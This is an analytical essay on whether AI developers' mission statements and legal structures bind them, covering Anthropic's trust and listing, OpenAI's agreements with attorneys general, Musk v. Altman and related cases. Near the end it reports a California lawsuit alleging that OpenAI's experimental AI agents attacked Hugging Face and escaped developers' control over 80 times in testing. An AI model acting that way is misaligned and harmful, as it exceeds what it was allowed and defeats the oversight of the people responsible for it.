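The comparison also has a selection problem, because looking only at frontier developers leaves out the organisations most likely to have put their mission before money. A company becomes a frontier developer by spending billions of dollars on computing, so a laboratory that turned investors away for the sake of its mission would probably never become one. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, long described its mission as contributing to humanity through AI research, which is as vague as anything at OpenAI. In 2024 it released a language model called OLMo along with the training data and code, but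 OLMo was not among the most capable models of its day, so a study of the frontier would exclude the institute.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses most of the directors | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | The nonprofit | Investors and customers |
| Anthropic | PBC with a separate trust | The trust | Investors and customers |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders | Google's other businesses |
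| xAI | Benefit corporation until 2024, now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk, as controlling shareholder | Investors and Musk's other businesses |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg, whose shares carry extra votes | Advertising |

### Anthropic's trust, founders and shareholders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The filing's summary of this duty doesn't rank the three, so a director could claim to be balancing them whether profit got 90 per cent of the weight or 10 per cent.

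Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Berkeley Law professor* that the mission "needs machinery". Anthropic's main mechanism is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The lawyers who helped design the Trust called it a "modest experiment" with a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The failsafe would let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

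The Trust's majority has been less secure in practice than it sounds. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that shortly before the listing the Trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was empty. Amodei, one of the other three directors, breaks ties as chief executive, so he would have had the deciding vote if those three had disagreed with the Trust's three. The trust agreement was also not public, so outsiders could not check exactly how stockholders might override the trustees.

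Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering of about $81 billion that the Associated Press called the biggest ever. Just before the listing, a company that the founders own together received a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Employees received a class of stock that votes only on certain questions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

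Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asked who at Anthropic can say no when its mission and commercial interests conflict. Formally, the trustees can, because they can replace a majority of the directors, who can dismiss Amodei. But OpenAI's directors also had the power to dismiss their CEO in November 2023, and most of those who used it lost their seats within days. OpenAI's staff got the decision reversed by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote on some matters, so they and the founders might be able to reverse a decision by the Trust without anyone resigning.

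People who buy the shares on the stock exchange have very little say. That should protect Amodei from investors who want him to release a model early, but also from those who want him to hold one back. This arrangement leaves such decisions to the founders, and it has no special connection to public benefit. Google's founders kept control through shares with extra votes when their company went public in 2004, as Zuckerberg later did at Facebook, and neither company was a public benefit corporation.

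### A training delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In the reasons quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

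This may be a case of a broad mission restraining commerce. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety-related projects. Anthropic did more than its investors had been led to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz took the registration statement to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

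The delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks this figure is slightly too low. A six-week delay can postpone these capabilities by only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The January run can presumably make up most of the lost time by starting with better methods than a November run would have had.

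Lifland's group was more impressed by another of Amodei's announcements. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The group predicts that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay because Anthropic would repeat it with every new model. It is still much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

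The delay can also be measured by progress on security and alignment, Amodei's stated aims, and not only by days of lost capability. Six weeks of work by an extra hundred people might improve both considerably, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published the standard it required and how far short of it the company had been in November.

The financial cost of the delay is also hard to estimate. Anthropic's existing products, which brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, stayed on sale. Its shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or they may have liked the caution. One morning's trading in a volatile new stock is too little evidence to tell which. Better security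 for the weights is in shareholders' interests anyway, because a thief who copied them would have Anthropic's most valuable asset.

OpenAI also paused model training, despite having a different legal form from Anthropic. Altman said that a security breach in the summer of 2026 had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's delay is the more interesting of the two because the company says it was not reacting to an incident. But neither pause depended on having a Long-Term Benefit Trust.

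Anthropic's mission supported delaying the run but did not require it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other developers to copy them. Amodei admits that this works better for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He could have started the run in November and defended that as loyal to the mission, arguing that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones. The mission's broad wording helped him explain his caution, much as the broad wording of OpenAI's mission helped its leaders explain taking investors' money.

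### From "solve intelligence" to "build AI responsibly"

DeepMind, founded in 2010, used to describe its plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, without saying who would benefit. By 2022, the company wrote of solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". The current mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, no longer mentions solving intelligence and adds a promise to act responsibly. The earlier goal suited a research institute because it could be finished, while a company can keep building AI for as long as people buy it.

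Commercial use of DeepMind's technology began under its old slogan, which doesn't fit the explanation that Google DeepMind changed its wording to make room for products. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and by 2016 it was using DeepMind's software to reduce the cost of cooling its data centres. The larger change came in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. The merged laboratory makes Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot.

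DeepMind's leaders had wanted legal protection for their aims. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's leaders reportedly thought that no single company should control powerful AI. Google had funded DeepMind's research through years of heavy losses and declined to give up control of the results.

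Google's executives could reorganise DeepMind without a flexible mission because Google owned the company. OpenAI's leaders had to explain each change to a nonprofit board, two attorneys general and a sceptical public, and they could use the mission to justify it. Even Google's more precise promise not to build AI for weapons, which it withdrew in 2025, was company policy and not part of DeepMind's mission. If broad wording is mainly useful for justifying changes to people who could block them, Google DeepMind should have needed it less than OpenAI did, and its history is consistent with that.

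### xAI and Meta

Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the mission of understanding "the true nature of the universe". He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a public benefit corporation, with a legal purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. The company made no announcement, and some lawyers missed the change. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* still called xAI a benefit corporation after OpenAI's plans to become one had been reported. Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. xAI kept its mission about the universe after dropping the legal duty, which is weak evidence that how grand a mission is has little to do with whether it is binding. It also shows how easily a company with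 one dominant owner can drop such a duty.

Meta's mission is about connecting people and doesn't mention AI or benefiting humanity. Nevertheless, for a while Meta gave away more of its AI models than its main American rivals did. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that open-source AI was necessary for a good future, and explained that Meta could afford it because its business wasn't selling access to models. But he had told an interviewer that April that he hadn't committed to releasing everything. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence, or ability far beyond that of humans. OpenAI had given a similar warning in its 2018 Charter. Meta therefore moved in the same direction as OpenAI, even though it had no broad AI mission to reinterpret and didn't need money from outside investors. Zuckerberg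 cited safety, but his 2024 letter suggests that a change in Meta's business would be another reason to stop giving models away.

### Do the companies converge on financial interest?

Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. It is the most direct attempt to establish whether legal form makes a difference, and she concludes that it mostly doesn't. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) writes that structures meant to balance commercial ambitions with wider responsibilities "cannot withstand financial pressure". She expects stock listings to make this worse, though she adds that they give activist shareholders new opportunities.

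Lévesque's reasoning starts from the companies' shared view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, which all three use to justify their unusual promises. All three also need enormous sums for computing, and whoever supplies the money expects a return. Anthropic had raised more than $30 billion by September 2025, and Lévesque cites its filing, in which it reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

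The AI Now Institute takes no money from corporations and campaigns against the concentration of power in the technology industry, so its reports are likely to be critical. That is not a reason to dismiss the comparison, since Anthropic's filing is not a neutral source about Anthropic either.

The comparison's main strength is the variety of its cases. If a nonprofit that became a PBC, a PBC with a trust and a division of an ordinary company all behave alike, legal form can't matter much. The sample is tiny, though, and only OpenAI changed its basic form during the period. Google was a for-profit company from the start, so its laboratory can hardly have converged on profit the way OpenAI did. The need for money shows that the companies are under pressure. To establish whether they gave in, researchers have to find individual decisions in which the mission and the need for money clearly conflicted.

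Those cases are hard to identify. A critic can say that Anthropic delays a model to protect its reputation and its weights, and therefore its profits, but can also attribute a release to profit. Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" would then be impossible to refute. A fairer version would define in advance what counts as a sacrifice, such as a decision that the company itself forecast would reduce its profits over five years.

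Amodei replies that Anthropic has made such sacrifices, and has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he had claimed only that the company had "tried to prioritize" prudence over profit. He agrees with Lévesque about the commercial pressure, and warns that it can spur a race to the bottom, but they disagree about whether a company can resist that pressure. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, sides with Lévesque and points out that Amodei's worries in September did not make him delay the stock listing.

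A better reply is that developers may differ in how much profit they give up for safety. Lévesque's finding could hold even if Anthropic gave up 5 per cent of its potential profit for safety and another developer gave up nothing. Both would look commercial next to a charity, but the difference could matter a great deal if it paid for the work that kept a dangerous model under control. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much each company spends on safety and how long it delays releasing models, not just whether they all seek profit.

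The "Race to the Top" makes that test harder to apply to Anthropic. If the company must be commercially successful to influence its rivals, almost any profitable decision also serves the mission. Altman's argument that people benefit from AI by using it has the same effect at OpenAI. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

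### Capital, competition and wording

If Lévesque is right that financial pressure overrides a developer's legal form, it may also override the wording of its mission. Meta and xAI give some support to this, since their missions are quite unlike OpenAI's and they have also built commercial AI businesses. A promise to benefit humanity is clearly not necessary for building one. But both companies had commercial owners from the beginning and never had to justify a move away from charitable status, so the comparison can't show whether broad wording made OpenAI's transition easier.

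The need for capital is also too simple an explanation of the pressure. Google and Meta pay for AI out of their advertising revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, by Mowshowitz's account, and more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. But it also had about $800 billion in computing commitments, roughly six times its cash. It chose to make these commitments because it expects to need that much computing to stay among the leaders, so its need for capital is largely a result of competition.

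Many employees describe the pressure in the same way. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement saying that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support tools that would let the field slow down together. They would have had less reason to ask if they thought a better mission statement or a better trust would be enough.

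*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that AI companies may have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders, when the greater threat to their missions comes from other groups in the technology industry. At OpenAI in November 2023, the threat came from the staff and Microsoft, none of whom had a vote on the board. Anthropic has since protected itself thoroughly against the votes of public shareholders, but it can't protect itself in the same way against a rival with a better model, or against researchers who could leave to work for that rival.

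## Can anyone enforce a broad mission?

Rivals and employees can pressure an AI developer, but neither is responsible for holding it to its mission. Enforcing a mission requires a standard for the company's conduct, someone with the authority to judge whether the company has met it, and a consequence if it hasn't. A speed limit, for example, works because drivers can read the number, police can stop them, and courts can fine them.

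A standard can be enforced without being a number. Many countries punish careless driving without listing every careless act, and after thousands of court cases most drivers know roughly what counts as careless. But no court has yet decided what a company must do for AGI to benefit all of humanity.

### What a charitable purpose protects

A charity that exists to feed hungry people in Ohio can't spend its money on a library, but one that exists to benefit humanity can. Neither may spend its money on expensive personal gifts for its chairman.

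A broad charitable purpose protects a charity's assets from private gain about as well as a narrow one, but it hardly limits how directors use those assets for the public. Courts usually leave that choice to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith.

Very few people can take directors to court for neglecting a charity's purpose. The state attorney general and the charity's own directors can, and donors sometimes can if they attached conditions to their gifts. Members of the public generally can't, because otherwise anyone in the world could sue a charity meant to benefit humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. Her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*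 (2025).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also has authority over OpenAI, because California supervises charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. Bonta set out this power in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which he made with OpenAI before its recapitalisation.

A broad mission can help these officials as well as directors. If OpenAI existed only to publish AI research, an attorney general could ask whether it had published any, but would struggle to explain what teenagers' use of chatbots had to do with its purpose. OpenAI's actual purpose concerns all of humanity, so almost any harm from its products is arguably relevant. Jennings's office called it a "public safety mission", although the best-known version of the mission statement doesn't mention safety. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI includes a clause on reducing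 risks to teenagers.

A broad mission favours the regulator when the company needs the regulator's consent, and otherwise favours the directors. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring, on which billions of dollars of investment depended. Its managers don't need either official's consent to set the price of ChatGPT.

The attorneys general could also check whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, which didn't depend on what the mission meant. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on this. One of Bonta's conditions for not objecting was that the deal be "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Valuing a stake in a fast-growing company is difficult, but bankers have methods for it, and nobody has a comparable method for valuing benefit to humanity.

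State officials have other interests too. Bonta's memorandum opens with OpenAI's importance to California's economy, including thousands of jobs, and in its first clause OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters in the state. A regulator who answered to all of humanity would be unlikely to start with one state's economy, though this doesn't show that Bonta was easier on OpenAI in return.

### The duty to balance interests

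A different body of law governs OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. Delaware's PBC statute requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of people affected by the company and the public benefit, as described in Anthropic's filing, but it assigns no weights to them. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

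For example, a PBC's directors might learn that delaying a model by three months would cost $2 billion and slightly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Whether they delayed the model or released it, they would probably satisfy the duty, provided they had read the evidence and had nothing personal to gain.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, which at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion would be about $17 billion worth. In a listed company, they must together hold 2 per cent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock listing therefore made it much easier for its shareholders to sue. At the early trading price on 30 November, a little over 20,000 shares would be enough.

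Customers, displaced workers and people who live near data centres can't sue under this rule, although directors are supposed to consider them. Directors without a conflict of interest are also largely protected from paying damages, so a shareholder who won might only get an order to change or reconsider a decision.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and lawsuits over the balancing duty have been rare. Judges have said little about the duty, so lawyers who advise on it have to rely mostly on the text of the statute.

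No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises its assets on humanity's behalf. Its trustees can replace directors, but an outsider who thinks the trustees are failing has little recourse. Google DeepMind is a laboratory within an ordinary company, and the mission statement on its website gives nobody a comparable legal claim.

#### Answerable to everyone, or to no one?

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, criticises giving corporate managers duties to many groups. Shareholders can use profits to judge a chief executive who serves only them. A chief executive who must also serve employees, customers and the environment can blame low profits on generosity to employees, and low wages on the need for profits. As a result, none of these groups may be able to hold managers accountable.

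Bebchuk and Tallarita also doubted that the other groups would gain much, because shareholders would still elect the directors, and executives' pay would still depend largely on the share price. They later studied sales of companies in states whose laws let directors consider the interests of employees and other groups. The directors had negotiated gains for shareholders and often for themselves, but little protection for anyone else.

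Colin Mayer, a professor at Oxford's business school, replied that the choice between shareholders and everyone else is false. In his view, a company should commit to a purpose, and its board should be accountable for achieving it. This works best if people can tell whether the company has achieved its purpose, so it would work better for a company that aims to halve the price of insulin than for one that aims to benefit humanity.

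Another reply, which suits AI developers better, is that accountability to shareholders protects shareholders and may not protect anyone else. If the worry is that a company will release a dangerous model because it is profitable, making its managers answer only to people who share the profits could increase the danger. A PBC's balancing duty at least lets directors give up some profit for safety without shareholders accusing them of neglecting their only duty, though it puts little pressure on directors who don't want to be careful.

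### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit brought OpenAI's charitable purpose before a jury, but the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed it. Musk originally made 26 claims. In an April court filing, OpenAI (2026) listed four that remained for trial against it and its leaders: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. The jury's verdict covered breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and a related claim that Microsoft had helped.

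In a charitable trust, someone holds property that they must use for a particular charitable purpose. Musk argued that his $38 million in donations had created one, and that Altman and Brockman breached it by moving the charity's staff and technology into a business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

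OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's gifts weren't specific enough to create a trust. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports.

#### A co-founder's difficulty in getting a hearing

Musk's right to sue was in doubt from early on. Lovely explained in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* (2025) that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk lacked standing, the legal right to sue, for most of his claims. The claim about his donations was more promising. Fortune (2025) reported that the whole case would depend on whether those gifts had created a charitable trust, but Musk had no written gift agreement.

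Musk and OpenAI were still arguing during the trial over whether he could sue. In briefs described by MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), Musk said that California law let him sue over the misuse of his donations because OpenAI had solicited them. OpenAI answered that the provisions he relied on had created no trust.

Musk had co-founded OpenAI, donated millions of dollars to it, had emails about the charity's purpose and could afford years of litigation. If his right to sue was uncertain, someone who had only believed the mission statement would have had almost no chance.

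#### Three weeks of evidence and a finding on time

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise, but she accepted it at once and said substantial evidence supported it.

The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk filed the federal lawsuit in August 2024, so he needed a breach that had happened, or that he could first have discovered, after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said he had realised only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI, that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust.

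Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive". Savitt has a point, because the jury had to choose between two accounts of what happened and when. But Musk is right that nobody ruled on the mission itself. According to The Decoder's (2026) description of the verdict form, the jurors answered only the questions about timing.

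Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In April he had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount donated. The expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had finished.

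A time limit on lawsuits makes gradual change harder to challenge. If a charity had promised never to take investors, its donors would know they had three years to sue from the day it took one. If it had promised only to benefit humanity, they would have no clear date to count from. They might wait to see whether the investors do any harm, and later learn that the three years began when the investors arrived. Musk's case fits this only partly, because he said OpenAI had made him a specific promise to remain a nonprofit.

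The trial would have clarified only part of the mission even if he had sued in time. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped the lawyers from presenting evidence on AI safety. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and that a second phase of the case, on competition law, might follow. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling on an appeal since.

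### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Bonta and Jennings had already obtained more from OpenAI by negotiating than Musk would in court. Bonta's memorandum, dated 27 October 2025, has 28 clauses, several of which specify how OpenAI must pursue its mission or who must check that it does.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What this adds to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and needs its written approval to change it | Protection against quiet rewording by the company |
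| 4 | The company publishes the Charter as the principles it will use | More detail |
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | A ranking of mission above money |
| 9 to 11 | The nonprofit's safety committee can demand changes or stop a release, even if the company's own risk limits allow it | A body with the power to judge |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Some independence |
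| 17 | The company publishes a report on its progress at least once a year | Evidence, but no measure of success |
| 18 | Nonprofit directors make themselves available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | Regular questions from a regulator |
| 19 and 20 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes, and pays for experts to review them | Time to object |
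| 24 | A San Francisco court settles disputes | A way to seek a consequence |

Clause 8 makes the largest difference. A PBC's directors could normally weigh the $2 billion cost of a delay against the risk of an accident, but OpenAI's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding a question of safety. They may still disagree about the mission, because the clause doesn't settle what "benefits all of humanity" means. One director might argue for release because the model would help millions of patients, and another might argue for delay because it could help someone make a weapon.

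The directors would also have to agree that the question was about safety. A plan to show advertisements to lonely people who talk to ChatGPT for six hours a day might count as a safety question or only a business one. If the directors decide it is a business question, the ordinary balancing duty applies.

Clause 17 has a similar weakness. The company must show progress toward its mission, but it may choose the measure. It could count users one year and medical discoveries the next.

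The notice period gives an attorney general time to review a change but no power to veto it. An attorney general who opposed a change would still have to persuade OpenAI or a judge to stop it. The notice period covers a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares and a move out of California. It doesn't cover releasing a risky model or closing a safety team.

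Jennings announced much the same conditions in Delaware, but her office said OpenAI would use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, whereas in California the company promised to publish the Charter. Some of those principles are fairly specific, including the conditional promise to help a rival project. Principles that OpenAI had posted on its website in 2018 thus became part of the terms on which a regulator let the transaction go ahead.

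Only the attorney general's office and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum, and neither can end it without the other's consent. The memorandum lists no fines. An employee who saw the company break clause 8 could report this to the attorney general, but the memorandum gives employees no right to sue.

### How OpenAI did in the first year

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented the agreement as a success, describing concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". OpenAI was similarly confident about its own conduct before the negotiations ended, writing in a May 2025 letter to Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations".

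Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit's board dismissing the chief executive in November 2023 is a counterexample, but the chief executive was back within days, which supports Weissman's broader point.

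Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the April 2025 open letter, noted that OpenAI's nonprofit has an exclusive right to appoint the company's directors but only a "non-exclusive" right to dismiss them. The coalition thought OpenAI's conduct might matter more than the legal terms, and published five indicators to watch over the following year.

A year after the agreement, an advocacy project published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which rated board control as "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The Foundation's board had grown to 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board.

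The appointment met the condition on any ordinary reading, although "current" director in clause 14 could have meant someone already on the board. The share of separate directors improved slightly, from one in eight to two in eleven. But if the nine shared directors agreed with one another, the other two could object but not block a decision.

The Report Card also lists OpenAI's business dealings with companies in which its leaders have a personal interest. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned shares. The contract gives the people who are supposed to put the mission first another reason to care about money, though it may still be sensible, since OpenAI needs many chips. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general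 have asked the financial regulator to examine Altman's dealings before any stock listing.

The Report Card is less careful about safety. It says OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission as part of the restructuring, which is true only of the tax returns. It also says OpenAI has "since" dissolved four safety teams, but its own longer account spreads those closures over about two years, so some must have come before the agreement. It makes a stronger point when it asks whether a few part-time directors on the safety committee have enough staff to supervise a company of OpenAI's size. Clauses 9 to 11 let the committee stop a release, but it can't use that power well without knowing what the company is doing.

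Neither attorney general appears to have published an overall assessment of the first year, so people outside OpenAI and the two offices can't tell what the regular meetings achieved. The strongest official criticism of OpenAI came in a lawsuit about something else.

### California's lawsuit over a cyberattack

In November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI gave investigators little useful information. No court has yet tested these allegations.

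According to the Report Card, OpenAI also responded to the incident by disclosing others and asking California's governor for stronger safety rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits.

Bonta relies on two laws that don't depend on OpenAI's mission. California's unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that harms or endangers a community. Bonta doesn't mention the mission or the memorandum in the complaint's introduction, though he does accuse OpenAI there of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", which sounds like the accusation that the company abandoned its mission.

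Bonta could apparently have used charity law, since he supervises the Foundation's assets. The complaint's introduction does not explain why he chose unfair competition law, but its standard is much easier to meet. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. A judge can compare that assurance with what happened. If Bonta argued instead that the tests failed to benefit humanity, OpenAI could answer that nobody can make powerful models safe without testing them.

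The case also has the other parts of accountability. The law entitles Bonta to sue, and he is seeking civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI change its conduct. Federal officials are taking a similar approach. The Report Card notes that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has no charitable parent, but officials can still question it about what it tells its customers.

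### What a stock listing adds

Lévesque's report closes with ways civil society groups can hold AI companies to their word. These include shareholder activism and the stricter accountability requirements that securities law imposes on listed companies.

Securities law governs what a company tells investors. Suppose a listed AI developer states in its annual report that it tests every model for 60 days before release. If it tests one for only 20 days and the share price falls when this becomes known, shareholders may be able to sue, and the financial regulator can investigate. A statement that the company aims to benefit humanity is much less useful to them. American courts often dismiss claims based on broad, optimistic statements, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

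The method also protects the public only through investors. If the company tested its models too briefly and its share price rose, the public might be in more danger, but shareholders would have no losses to sue over.

Activist shareholders at Anthropic can ask awkward questions and attract publicity, but they can't outvote the founders. A lawsuit over the balancing duty may be more useful than activism, even though the duty is weak, because it requires only $2 million of stock rather than a majority.

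### The main obstacle

OpenAI's mission is hard to enforce because the wording is vague, the boards overlap and few people can sue. The limit on who can sue is probably the most important reason.

OpenAI's history shows that better wording doesn't help much when nobody enforces it. The phrase about financial return stayed in OpenAI's tax filings after it took on investors, and officials could have challenged it but apparently didn't. In 2025, two attorneys general obtained large changes to OpenAI's plans, even though its mission was extremely broad.

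A vague mission is harder to enforce against everyday product decisions than against changes of ownership and control. Even a determined attorney general would struggle to prove that a particular price, advertisement or release date fails to benefit humanity. When ownership or control changes, officials can ask who gained and whether the charity received a fair price.

Overlapping boards matter because only directors can act quickly and with inside information. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would have to restrain a company that they also help run. OpenAI could fix this without a change in the law by appointing more directors who, like Christiano, sit only on the Foundation's board. But Altman's return in November 2023 showed that separate boards might not be enough.

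The mission stays vague for longer because few people can sue to enforce it. Courts make words like "careless" clearer by applying them to one case after another. The few officials who could bring a case over "benefits all of humanity" have preferred to negotiate or use other laws. That may have been the right choice, since negotiation brought results in months, but it has left the phrase as vague as before.

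Letting everyone sue would create other problems. The person who tried hardest to enforce OpenAI's purpose owned a competing AI company, and Savitt accused him of using the lawsuit to attack a competitor. Other rivals could do the same, and a charity might spend its money on lawyers. Allowing more lawsuits also wouldn't make it easier for judges to decide whether a developer is following its mission. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* points out that experts disagree about whether fast or cautious AI development serves the public interest, and that even an agreed answer would be hard to turn into rules for a company.

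*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that consulting the public is not enough and that people must also be able to contest a company's claim to serve them. California already allows this in a limited way. Attorney General Bonta can authorise a private person to sue over a charity in the state's name, so he could refuse competitors and approve, say, a consumer group with no product to sell. The group would then have to convince a judge that a specific OpenAI decision had left humanity worse off.

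## Would a more precise mission bind a developer better?

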